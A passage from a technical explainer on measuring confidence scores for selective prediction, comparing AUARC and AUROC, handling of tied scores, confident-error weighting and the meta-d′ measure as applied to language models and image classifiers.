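The gap between the random baseline and the oracle depends on the model's accuracy. A model that is right half of the time has a random baseline of 0.50 and an oracle AUARC of 0.847. At 95% accuracy, these values are 0.950 and 0.999. The first model therefore cannot reach an AUARC of 0.95, while the second would be expected to score that by rejecting answers at random. This is why some researchers normalise the area before comparing models.

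### What each error costs

AUARC can also be calculated by starting from 1 and subtracting a cost for each error. Suppose the answer in position $p$ from the top is wrong. It has no effect while the system accepts fewer than $p$ answers. Once the system accepts $k$ answers, with $k$ at least $p$, the error lowers their accuracy by $1/k$. AUARC averages over all $n$ steps, so the total cost of the error is

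$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For ten answers, the costs are:

| Position of the error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

An error in the top position lowers AUARC 29 times as much as one in the bottom position, because the top answer is included whenever any answer is accepted. Score B has errors in positions 5, 7 and 8. Together they lower AUARC by 0.166, from 1 to 0.834, the same value as before.

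Score A ranked the same answers ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗. The error at the top lowers its AUARC by 0.293, while the two at the bottom together lower it by only 0.031. The resulting AUARC is 0.676, slightly below the average for random rankings, even though both scores have an AUROC of 0.667.

If an error in position $p$ swaps places with a correct answer just below it, AUARC rises by $1/(np)$. In the example, such a swap between the top two positions changes AUARC by 0.1, and one between the bottom two changes it by 0.011. Either swap changes AUROC by the same amount, 1/21.

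For a large sample, the sum in brackets is close to $\ln(n/p)$. The ratio $p/n$ is the share of answers with at least as much confidence as the error, so if $G$ is the error's confidence percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1, then $p/n$ is about $1 - G$. The weight on the error is therefore

$$-\ln(1 - G)$$

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) prove this for AURC in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, and the same weights apply to AUARC because the two areas add up to one. The weight is 0.69 for an error at the median confidence, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th. The weights average exactly 1 over all answers, which also explains why a random ranking gets the plain accuracy. Errors above about the 63rd percentile count more than average. Whether confident errors deserve so much extra weight depends on how a system will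 use the scores.

AUARC from a small test can therefore depend heavily on a few answers. Zhou and colleagues calculate how far the sample weights are likely to be from the true ones. With 1,000 answers, the typical error is about 0.03 for an answer in the middle of the ranking, but about 0.8 for the second most confident answer. The sample is enough to identify accurately which answers are near the middle of the population, but not to determine whether the second most confident one belongs at the 99.7th percentile, where the weight is 5.8, or the 99.95th, where it is 7.6.

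Zhou and colleagues also tested the estimates on image classifiers and on models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews. They split each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and compared the AURC of each batch with that of the whole test set. The usual formula became more accurate as the batches grew. SELE, an alternative that other researchers had proposed because it is easy to use in training, remained well below the full AURC.

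Since the weights are easy to compute, developers can also train models with them. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small image classifier with different loss functions. Copies trained with the usual cross-entropy loss averaged an AURC of 0.0497, compared with 0.0447 for copies trained with the AURC weights. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights as rewards for language models. The model gains an answer's weight if the answer is correct and loses it if the answer is wrong, so higher confidence increases both the reward and the penalty. The method ranks answers within each training batch because ranking the whole dataset at every step would take too long.

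### Tied scores

All of these formulas assume that no two answers have the same confidence. But language models often produce ties, especially when they state their confidence as a round number. A threshold can't separate tied answers, so selective accuracy is undefined at rejection rates that would reject only some of them, and the evaluator has to choose how to fill in the curve there.

Suppose we round score B so that the first six answers have a confidence of 0.95 and the last four have 0.80. Five of the first six are correct. Depending on the threshold, we now accept all ten answers (70% accuracy), the first six (83.3%), or none. There are three common ways to draw the rest of the curve.

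With stepwise interpolation, selective accuracy stays constant until the rejection rate reaches the next available threshold. It is 70% for rejection rates from 0 up to 40%, and 83.3% after that. The area under the curve is $0.4 \times 0.700 + 0.6 \times 0.833 = 0.780$.

Another option is to calculate the expected accuracy if the system orders tied answers at random. To reject 20% of the answers, it would accept the top six and two of the last four, chosen at random. On average, six of those eight would be correct, or 75%. When the system accepts six or fewer answers, they all come from the top group, so the expected accuracy stays at 83.3%. The area under the resulting curve is 0.796.

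Several papers use this second rule in slightly different forms. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, calculates the expected risk directly. Herzog and colleagues replace each tied answer's error with the group's average error, which gives the same result. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* breaks ties at random 50 times and averages the areas. One of its signals was a yes/no flag, which produces many ties, so without such a rule the result would have depended on the order in which the software stored the tied answers.

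The third option, straight-line interpolation, joins the available points. Accuracy rises from 70% at a rejection rate of 0% to 83.3% at a rejection rate of 40%, then to the fixed end point of 100% at a rejection rate of 100%. The area under the curve is 0.857.

| Rule for ties | AUARC of rounded score B |
|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0.780 |
| Random order within ties | 0.796 |
| Straight lines | 0.857 |

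The straight-line result is too high. Rounding removed most of the information in score B, including the fact that its top four answers were all correct, yet the AUARC went up. The original score's AUARC is only 0.849 even if we also use straight lines for it.

Most of the inflation comes from the fixed end point. At a rejection rate of 70%, the straight line has an accuracy of 91.7%. But the system would have to choose three of the six tied answers, and without more information, no method of choosing them has an expected accuracy above 83.3%. The line rises only because the evaluator set its other end to 100%, by convention, for the case where no answers are left. In general, if the top group contains a share $t$ of all answers and has accuracy $q$, the line to the end point adds $t(1-q)/2$ to the area, so it adds more when the top group is less accurate. Here it adds 0.05 of the 0.077 difference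 between straight lines and steps.

In the extreme case, the score is constant and every answer is tied, so the curve is a single straight line from the model's accuracy $a$ to 1, and the area is $(1 + a)/2$. With an accuracy of 70%, the AUARC would be 0.85 even though the score contains no information. Stepwise interpolation and randomly ordering the tied answers both give 0.70. Gogulapati avoids the problem by leaving the risk undefined when the system accepts nothing.

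A straight line is correct for tied answers on a ROC curve, but not on an accuracy-rejection curve. Each ROC axis divides by a fixed number, the total of correct or wrong answers, so accepting a random half of a tied group moves the system halfway along the line on average. Selective accuracy divides by the number of accepted answers, which grows as the system accepts more of the group, so random selection follows a curve. If each group is less accurate than the answers with higher confidence, this curve lies below the straight line.

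### How much ties matter for language models

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) measured the effect on real models. They first asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%.

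This leaves an operator with few thresholds to choose from. Rejecting 23.6% of the reviews gave 97.9% accuracy. To reach 98%, the operator would have to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7% accuracy.

Merdjanovska and colleagues then compared five confidence scores on four datasets covering film reviews, question topics and the relevance of products to searches. The first score was the model's stated confidence, and the second came from asking for its two best guesses with a confidence for each. Two more came from sampling four replies: the average stated confidence, and the share that agreed on the most common label, which they call consistency sampling. The last was the probability of the label's tokens. The table shows the average AUARC of each score under two of the rules for ties.

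| Confidence score | Straight lines | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average stated confidence of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Consistency sampling fell from first place to last. With four samples it can take only a few values, so very large groups of answers tie. Token probabilities rarely tie, and their AUARC didn't change. The average of four stated confidences has more distinct values than a single one, and its AUARC fell by only 0.007.

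The first column is misleading. Random scores had an AUARC of 0.652, so a constant score with the same accuracy would have got about 0.826 when the points are joined with straight lines, which is higher than any of the five real scores.

AUROC also ranks consistency sampling last, at 0.573, which supports the stepwise result. AUROC counts each tie as half a pair, so it doesn't have the problem with the end point. The rest of the stepwise ranking is less secure. The top two scores are only 0.003 apart, and the methods use different prompts, which can change the model's labels, and therefore its accuracy, as well as its confidence.

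Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern. Consistency sampling fell from 0.814 to 0.703 and dropped from first to last among the four methods available for that model. Letting the models reason before answering didn't remove the ties, and asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 9 made them more common.

Straight-line interpolation is widespread partly because scikit-learn, a popular Python library, has a function for AUROC but none for AUARC. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the public code of several earlier projects, including that of Lin and colleagues, and found that they used scikit-learn's general area function, which connects points with straight lines. Another package, LM-Polygraph, ranks every answer separately and breaks ties at random. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider this close to straight-line interpolation and also too generous. That is fair for ties lower in the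 ranking, but within the top group random ordering keeps the expected accuracy flat, so it avoids the largest source of inflation.

They recommend stepwise interpolation as the standard. Stepwise interpolation describes a system that can only move its threshold, while the random-order rule describes one that can also accept a random part of a tied group. Either choice is defensible, but a paper should state which it used, how it treated the end point, and how many distinct confidence values there were. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a high AUARC comes from a good ranking or from ties.

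Token probabilities can also remove most of the ties. When a model writes "95", it has assigned probabilities to other digits as well, and Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to calculate an expected value for each digit. If the first digit had an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, it would contribute 88 instead of 90. On SST-2, this increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630, and the operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%. Across the four datasets, the stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, slightly above the best of the other five scores. The method needs only one reply per question, but the model must return token probabilities.

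## When AUROC and AUARC rank two confidence scores differently

AUROC and AUARC can rank two confidence scores for the same answers in opposite orders. This happens because the two measures differ in how heavily they penalize an error at each position in the ranking of answers. Accuracy can't be the reason, because both scores rank the same answers.

### One error at the top

Scores A and B from the ten-answer example show the difference most simply.

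| | Ranking | Accuracy | AUROC | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Score B | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.834 |
| Random order (average) | – | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.700 |

By AUROC, score A is better than chance and as good as score B. By AUARC, it is worse than a random order.

Each error lowers AUROC in proportion to the number of correct answers ranked below it, so score A's top error lowers it as much as score B's three errors combined.

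An error lowers AUARC much more when it is near the top of the ranking. This one error lowers the area by 0.293, nearly as much as three errors in random positions (0.30 on average), and placing the other two errors at the very bottom does not make up for it.

The effect persists in a larger sample. Replacing each of the ten answers with 100 of the same kind would leave AUROC at 0.667 for both scores, while AUARC would be about 0.65 for A and 0.85 for B.

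A small change makes the two metrics rank the scores in strictly opposite orders. Moving score A's highest-ranked error down one place raises its AUROC to 0.714, above score B's. Its AUARC rises to 0.776, still below score B's 0.834.

When errors are rare, an error at the very top of the confidence ranking lowers AUROC about twice as much as one in the middle. For AUARC, this ratio has no upper limit. An error with only 0.1% of answers ranked above it lowers AUARC ten times as much as one in the middle.

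### When the two measures must agree

Both measures can be calculated from the same list of numbers. Let $c_k$ be the number of correct answers among the $k$ most confident. If no scores are tied,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\sum_k c_k - n_c(n_c+1)/2}{n_c\, n_w}, \qquad \text{AUARC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{c_k}{k}$$

The AUROC formula is equivalent to the earlier rank formula because a correct answer in position $p$ is counted once in each of $c_p, \dots, c_n$. That makes $n-p+1$ times in total, which equals its rank from the bottom.

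With the answers fixed, only $c_k$ can differ between the two scores in these formulas, so we can compare the scores by subtracting one list of counts from the other.

| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Correct under B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B's lead in correct answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
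| B's lead in selective accuracy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.11 | 0 |

The difference in AUROC depends on the sum of the third row, which is 0. The difference in AUARC is the average of the last row, which is 0.158. A lead of one correct answer makes a difference of 1 in accuracy when the system accepts one answer, but only 1/9 when it accepts nine.

If one score's accuracy-rejection curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere, both sums are positive, so AUROC and AUARC must rank the two scores the same way. Davis and Goadrich (2006) prove a closely related theorem in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. For a fixed set of answers, one ROC curve lies above another everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. If correct answers are the positive class, precision is selective accuracy, and recall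 is the share of all correct answers that the system accepts.

AUROC and AUARC can disagree only if the curves cross, although many pairs of crossing curves still get the same order from both. If the curves cross once and the measures disagree, AUARC is higher for the score that leads at low coverage, and AUROC is higher for the one that leads at high coverage. The reverse can't happen because AUARC divides by $k$, which gives leads at low coverage more weight relative to later ones. If the curves cross several times, the disagreement can go in either direction.

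Davis and Goadrich also give an extreme example, with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. The first of two rankings has a smaller area under the ROC curve than the second (0.813 versus 0.875) but a much larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.514 versus 0.038). The first ranking puts more than half of the positives near the top, where precision is high. The area under the precision-recall curve is not AUARC, since it averages precision over recall instead of coverage. No ranking of these data could have an AUARC above 0.056, because so few cases are positive.

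### Close comparisons of language-model scores

*LProp* (2026) reports two such disagreements. It compares confidence scores for an agent that uses the model Qwen3-8B and answered 1,024 questions each from StrategyQA and HotpotQA. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one document. All the scores were computed for the same fixed answers.

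| Dataset | Score | AUROC | AUARC | Accuracy at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Semantic entropy | 0.692 | 0.753 | 74.48% |
| StrategyQA | Length-normalised entropy | 0.679 | 0.758 | 72.38% |
| HotpotQA | Length-normalised entropy | 0.720 | 0.790 | 76.43% |
| HotpotQA | Token entropy | 0.713 | 0.794 | 76.15% |

On each dataset, the score with the higher AUROC also gives higher accuracy at 70% coverage, but it has the lower AUARC. The other score must therefore give higher accuracy at some other coverage, and if the curves cross only once, it does so below 70%. An operator who planned to reject 30% of the StrategyQA answers would get higher accuracy with semantic entropy, despite its lower AUARC.

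These differences are small. On HotpotQA, the gap at 70% coverage is two answers out of 717, so another sample of questions could easily reverse it. When one score was clearly better, both measures ranked it first. A trained estimator that *LProp* introduces had the highest AUROC and AUARC in all three settings tested.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* shows more directly where a lead comes from. After each step of a model's reasoning, the model finishes the solution five times, and the study calculates the entropy of the five answers. One signal is the entropy after the last step, and another is the number of times the entropy rose. A yes/no flag records whether it ever rose. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,300 school maths problems, with the study's risks converted to accuracies.

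| Signal | AUROC | AUARC | Average accuracy up to 73.7% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy after the last step | 0.728 | 0.874 | 0.881 |
| Number of rises | 0.700 | 0.877 | 0.895 |
| Whether it ever rose | 0.667 | 0.869 | 0.890 |

Last-step entropy has the best AUROC but the lowest accuracy over the more confident part of the ranking. It does better at the less confident end, where it identifies the answers most likely to be wrong. When accuracy is averaged only up to 73.7% coverage, even the flag beats it, although the flag has the lowest AUROC and AUARC of the three. Ties may be part of the reason, because last-step entropy is zero on every problem where the five answers agree, so it can't rank those problems against each other.

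### The CIFAR-10 reversal

In the best-known real example, Traub and colleagues (2024) compared two confidence methods for image classification, Monte Carlo dropout and Deep Gamblers, on CIFAR-10. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with different units switched off at random and uses the entropy of the averaged prediction as an uncertainty score. Deep Gamblers trains a classifier with an extra output for declining to answer and uses that output to judge confidence.

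Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, yet Monte Carlo dropout had the better area under the risk-coverage curve. The two methods gave different answers, so accuracy wasn't held fixed, but Deep Gamblers' higher accuracy should have helped it.

A few confident errors decided the result. Deep Gamblers made 446 errors, and the four most confident produced the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. Traub and colleagues found that many of the images behind both methods' most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the area under the curve partly measured which method agreed with the dataset's mistakes.

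Traub and colleagues also constructed a small example with 20 predictions and three scores. Two of the scores have the same accuracy and AUROC, but one has a worse risk-coverage area because of a single confident error. The third score has lower accuracy and lower AUROC than the one with the confident error, but still has a better risk-coverage area. They conclude that the risk-coverage area is unsuitable for comparing methods in general, and note that the area under the accuracy-rejection curve has the same problem.

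### How much should a confident error count?

Traub and colleagues object to the heavy weight because benchmarks usually aren't designed for a particular threshold. They want each swap toward a perfect ranking to improve the measure by the same amount, as it does with AUROC. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, using an alternative area without the steep weights changed the top three on five datasets. This shows that the choice of weights affects published rankings, but it doesn't show which choice is right.

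Researchers have a similar dispute over the area under the precision-recall curve. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this area weights each false positive by the inverse of the share of cases the threshold accepts. AUARC has the same kind of weight, the $1/k$ in the formula above. McDermott and colleagues argue that without a specified use, there is no reason to value correcting one misordered pair over another, so a measure should treat them all equally. They recommend giving more weight to high-scoring mistakes when false positives are especially harmful.

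They also found, in a simulation, that the heavy weight can favor one group over another. In one group 5% of cases were positive, and in the other 1%. They shuffled the ranking slightly many times, each time keeping the version with the largest area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC rose in the first group and fell in the second. When they selected by overall AUROC instead, AUROC rose in both groups. AUARC could have a similar bias, since the top of a confidence ranking consists mostly of answers on subjects the model finds easy. A developer who selects scores by AUARC might improve the ranking on easy subjects and neglect harder ones.

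Herzog and colleagues argue for weighting confident errors heavily in their malware study. Raising the confidence threshold rejects uncertain errors but keeps confident ones, which they describe as "silent to the rejection mechanism". If a detector labels a malicious app safe with high confidence, nobody reviews the app. Two detectors can have the same AUROC even if one makes many more of these confident errors, so Herzog and colleagues use the area under the risk-coverage curve, minus the oracle's area, as their main measure of ranking. They use AUROC to track whether a detector's confidence scores get worse over time at separating its errors from its correct answers.

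The choice of weights mattered less in Herzog and colleagues' data than it did for Traub and colleagues. The alternative area ranked the confidence scores in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91). Herzog and colleagues' simulated deployment also gives little support for weighting confident errors heavily. Its quota for human review averaged 11.7% of each month's apps, so a detector that met the quota would accept about 88% of them. At that coverage, errors in the middle of the ranking are accepted along with confident ones. They cover this case with additional measures, including accuracy at the quota.

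Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust, or Don't Predict* that existing areas, including AUARC, don't penalise confident mistakes enough, and that two models with the same risk-coverage area can distribute their errors very differently. They propose adding up the confidence of the accepted right answers and subtracting the confidence of the accepted wrong ones. The result depends on the values of the scores as well as their order, so recalibrating a model can change it. None of these measures reflect how harmful a mistake is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with the same sequence of right and wrong answers have the same risk-coverage area even if one system's errors do more harm.

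In the formulas with $c_k$, both measures give every coverage the same weight, but AUROC adds up the *number* of correct answers accepted, while AUARC averages the *share* of accepted answers that are correct. If a system accepts ten answers out of 1,000, one more error among them lowers the number by one and the share by ten percentage points. The number matters to an operator who wants to limit the total mistakes that get through, while the share matters to a user who sees only the accepted answers and must decide how much to trust them.

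### Accepting 20% or 95% of the answers

A deployed system has one threshold, or a few, and an error matters only if it falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Scores C and D place the 100 errors as follows, spread evenly within each part of the ranking.

| | Score C | Score D |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 200 most confident answers | 20 | 0 |
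| Errors in the next 750 | 35 | 90 |
| Errors in the last 50 | 45 | 10 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| AUARC | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Selective accuracy at 20% coverage | 90% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy at 95% coverage | 94.2% | 90.5% |

A system might publish only the 20% of answers with the highest confidence, without review. Score C is useless for this, because the answers it accepts are no more accurate than the model's answers overall. Score D lets no errors through. Only AUARC ranks D above C, which is the right order for this use.

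This use justifies weighting high-confidence errors heavily, but not as steeply as AUARC does. AUARC penalises an error in position 1 more than four times as heavily as one in position 200. With the threshold fixed at 200 answers, the system accepts both errors, and both lower its accuracy equally. The extra penalty makes sense only if the operator might later tighten the threshold, because the error in position 1 would be the last to be rejected.

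Another use might be an assistant that answers nearly everything and passes only the 50 least certain cases to a person. Score C is much better here, because the 50 cases passed on contain 45 errors, compared with 10 under score D. AUROC ranks the two scores correctly, and critics of AUARC's heavy weight on confident errors are right that it misleads in this case. Under score C the 20 confident errors still reach the user, but under score D so do the 90 errors in the middle, which are no less harmful.

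AUROC isn't tailored to this second use either, because the assistant benefits only from changes that move errors into the last 50 places. If the approximate range of coverage is known, a measure limited to that range is more informative. When abstaining is highly undesirable, *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) uses a partial AUROC limited to thresholds that reject at most 20% of the correct answers, and also reports accuracy at 50% and 80% coverage. The equivalent for the stricter system would be the average selective accuracy over low coverages, such as 10% to 30%.

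### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When AUROC and AUARC rank two scores differently, the first step is to plot both accuracy-rejection curves on the same axes. The crossing point shows which score is better at the coverage the system will use. A deep dip at very high rejection rates suggests a few confident errors, while a curve that is lower over a wide range suggests a problem with more of the ranking. The two ROC curves are also worth plotting because differences at strict confidence thresholds often occupy only a thin strip on the left side of the plot.

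The next step is to list the ten most confident errors under each score, with the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. A person can read 20 cases in a few minutes, and on CIFAR-10 this was enough to reveal the doubtful labels. If a label is wrong, both measures need to be recalculated with the corrected label. Some of the most confident answers marked as correct are also worth checking, because checking the errors alone can only raise the model's accuracy.

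The next step is to remove the listed errors from both rankings and recalculate, so that the two scores are still compared on the same answers. In the ten-answer example, removing score A's highest-ranked error from both rankings raises A's AUARC to 0.961. Score B's becomes 0.875 or 0.897, depending on where it ranked that error. Score A now leads on both measures, so B's whole advantage in AUARC came from that one answer.

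The test only shows how much of the result depends on a few cases. It doesn't prove that score A is better, because removing its worst mistake was bound to help it. If the order stays the same without the listed errors, the difference comes from a larger part of the ranking and is more likely to hold on new questions. If the order changes, the AUARC comparison is fragile even if the test set is large. Bootstrapping shows the same fragility, since any given answer is missing from about 37% of resamples.

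Evidence from a few errors can still point to a real problem. If the labels are right and the system will accept only its most confident answers, those errors matter most, and the remedy is to collect more answers from the top of the ranking. This takes fewer labels than enlarging the whole test set, because confidence scores can be computed without labels. A developer can run the model on 20,000 new questions and label only the most confident 1% under each score, which is at most 400 answers for two scores. That gives 200 labeled answers for each score, compared with ten in the top 1% of a 1,000-question test set.

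## Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Two models usually differ in accuracy, unlike two confidence scores for the same answers, and this is another reason AUROC and AUARC can rank the models differently. Suppose models M1 and M2 answer the same ten questions, and we rank each model's answers by its confidence.

| Model | Ranking | Accuracy | AUROC | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | 50% | 0.96 | 0.803 |
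| M2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 90% | 0.44 | 0.915 |

M1 has the higher AUROC because its confidence score orders answers better. It puts 24 of M1's 25 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in the right order, while M2's score does so for four of nine. M2 has the higher AUARC because it is more accurate. A random order would give M2 an average AUARC of 0.900, so its confidence score adds only 0.015, while M1's score adds 0.303 to a random average of 0.500.

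An operator should still choose M2. The two models have the same selective accuracy up to 60% coverage, and M2 is more accurate after that, with 87.5% against 62.5% at 80% coverage. M1's score is good for detecting errors, but M2 doesn't make most of those errors.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that when two models are equally accurate, AUROC and accuracy-rejection curves can disagree about them only if the models' curves cross. When accuracies differ, as they do for M1 and M2, the measures can disagree even if the curves don't cross. M2's accuracy-rejection curve is never below M1's, but its AUROC is less than half as high.

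A less accurate model can be the better choice when an operator needs a specific selective accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better risk-coverage area than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it couldn't reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

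### Different models make different errors

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that AUROCs for detecting errors are not directly comparable between models, because each model's errors define a separate classification problem. M1's score has to separate five right answers from five wrong ones, and M2's has to separate nine right answers from one wrong one. This argument counts against treating AUROC as a measure of confidence quality that is independent of accuracy.

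Ding and colleagues give an example in which we know in advance which model is better. They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 images. Then they counted the 300 correct predictions with the lowest confidence as wrong, leaving every confidence score unchanged. The altered model is no better than the original at any threshold, and its accuracy is lower, at 92.3% instead of 95.3%. But its AUROC is higher, at 0.981 instead of 0.937, because the new errors all have low confidence and are therefore easy to detect.

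The area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class, rose even more, from 0.43 to 0.92. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) describes the same difficulty with that measure, which can increase because a model detects its errors better or because it makes more of them.

The effect on AUROC depends on which answers the worse model gets wrong. If 300 random correct predictions had become errors instead, the new errors would have the same confidence as typical correct answers. AUROC would then be about $(470 \times 0.937 + 300 \times 0.5)/770 = 0.77$, well below the original.

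A more accurate model may fix the mistakes a weaker one was unsure about, leaving errors with confidence scores just like those of its correct answers, or it may fix mistakes the weaker model was confident about. Galil and colleagues found both patterns. In one family of image classifiers, DLA, AUROC improved as the networks became larger and more accurate, and in another, XCiT, it got worse. They correctly argue, against Ding and colleagues, that AUROC doesn't simply reward low accuracy, but this doesn't answer Ashukha and colleagues' objection. Even if accuracy and AUROC were unrelated on average, a particular difference in AUROC could still come from which answers the models got right rather than from their confidence scores.

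### Human confidence and meta-d′

Psychologists faced the same problem when they asked people to rate their confidence in their own answers. *The future of metacognition research* notes that the area under the type 2 ROC curve doesn't depend on whether someone tends to give high or low ratings, but does change with performance on the task itself.

Signal detection theory explains why. Suppose a person has to say whether each stimulus is of type S1 or S2. In the simplest model, every stimulus produces an internal signal on a single scale, and the signals for each type follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two means is called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

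$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of S2 stimuli that the person calls S2, the false-alarm rate is the share of S1 stimuli that the person calls S2, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

An ideal observer calls a stimulus S2 if the signal is above the midpoint between the means, and its confidence increases with the signal's distance from the midpoint. With a $d'$ of 1, the observer is right 69% of the time and has a type 2 AUROC of 0.66. With a $d'$ of 2, it is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.80. The observer uses all the available information in both cases, so the difference in AUROC comes entirely from the difficulty of the task. AUROC rises with accuracy here, the opposite of the DenseNet example.

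A measure called meta-$d'$ corrects for this. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio. If a person has a $d'$ of 2 but their ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1, their M-ratio is 0.5.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, whether sentences came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing from a sentence. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each combination of model and task had 10,000 or 20,000 trials. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

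AUROC largely followed $d'$, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks even though the M-ratio didn't. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on film reviews, but a lower AUROC, though this comparison changes both the model and the task. When the models did the same task, AUROC closely followed the M-ratio. The confound seems most serious when the questions differ, but three models are too few to show that using the same test always prevents it.

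*Measuring metacognitive performance* found that even the M-ratio isn't fully independent of task performance, and that its test-retest reliability is quite poor with the usual number of trials. Rahnev's *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* tested how 17 measures depend on task performance and on biases in responding. Servajean and Servajean report that Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default.

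The result also depends on how the model reports its confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used meta-$d'$ to compare confidence scales for language models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that a scale from 0 to 20 gave better metacognitive efficiency than one from 0 to 100, on which more than 75% of responses fell on three values. A comparison between models can therefore depend partly on which scale suits each model.

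A bigger limitation is that meta-$d'$ needs a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that a model answering an open-ended question doesn't make one. If a researcher uses "correct" and "incorrect" in place of S1 and S2, $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. *Metacognition in LLMs* cites work in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked models in exactly opposite orders, but that reversal means little if the questions were open-ended.

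Cacioli instead measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The numerator is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, and the denominator is the entropy of correctness, which measures the total uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The ratio is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if confidence fully determines it. For four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the ratio ranged from 0.151 to 0.300 on 5,000 trivia questions. This ratio and AUROC ranked the four models in the same order.

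Cacioli also calculated how much accuracy improved when each model kept only the more confident half of its answers. The last column below shows that improvement as a fraction of the largest improvement possible at the model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy at 50% coverage | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 74.0% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 82.8% | 59% |
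| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 80.1% | 47% |

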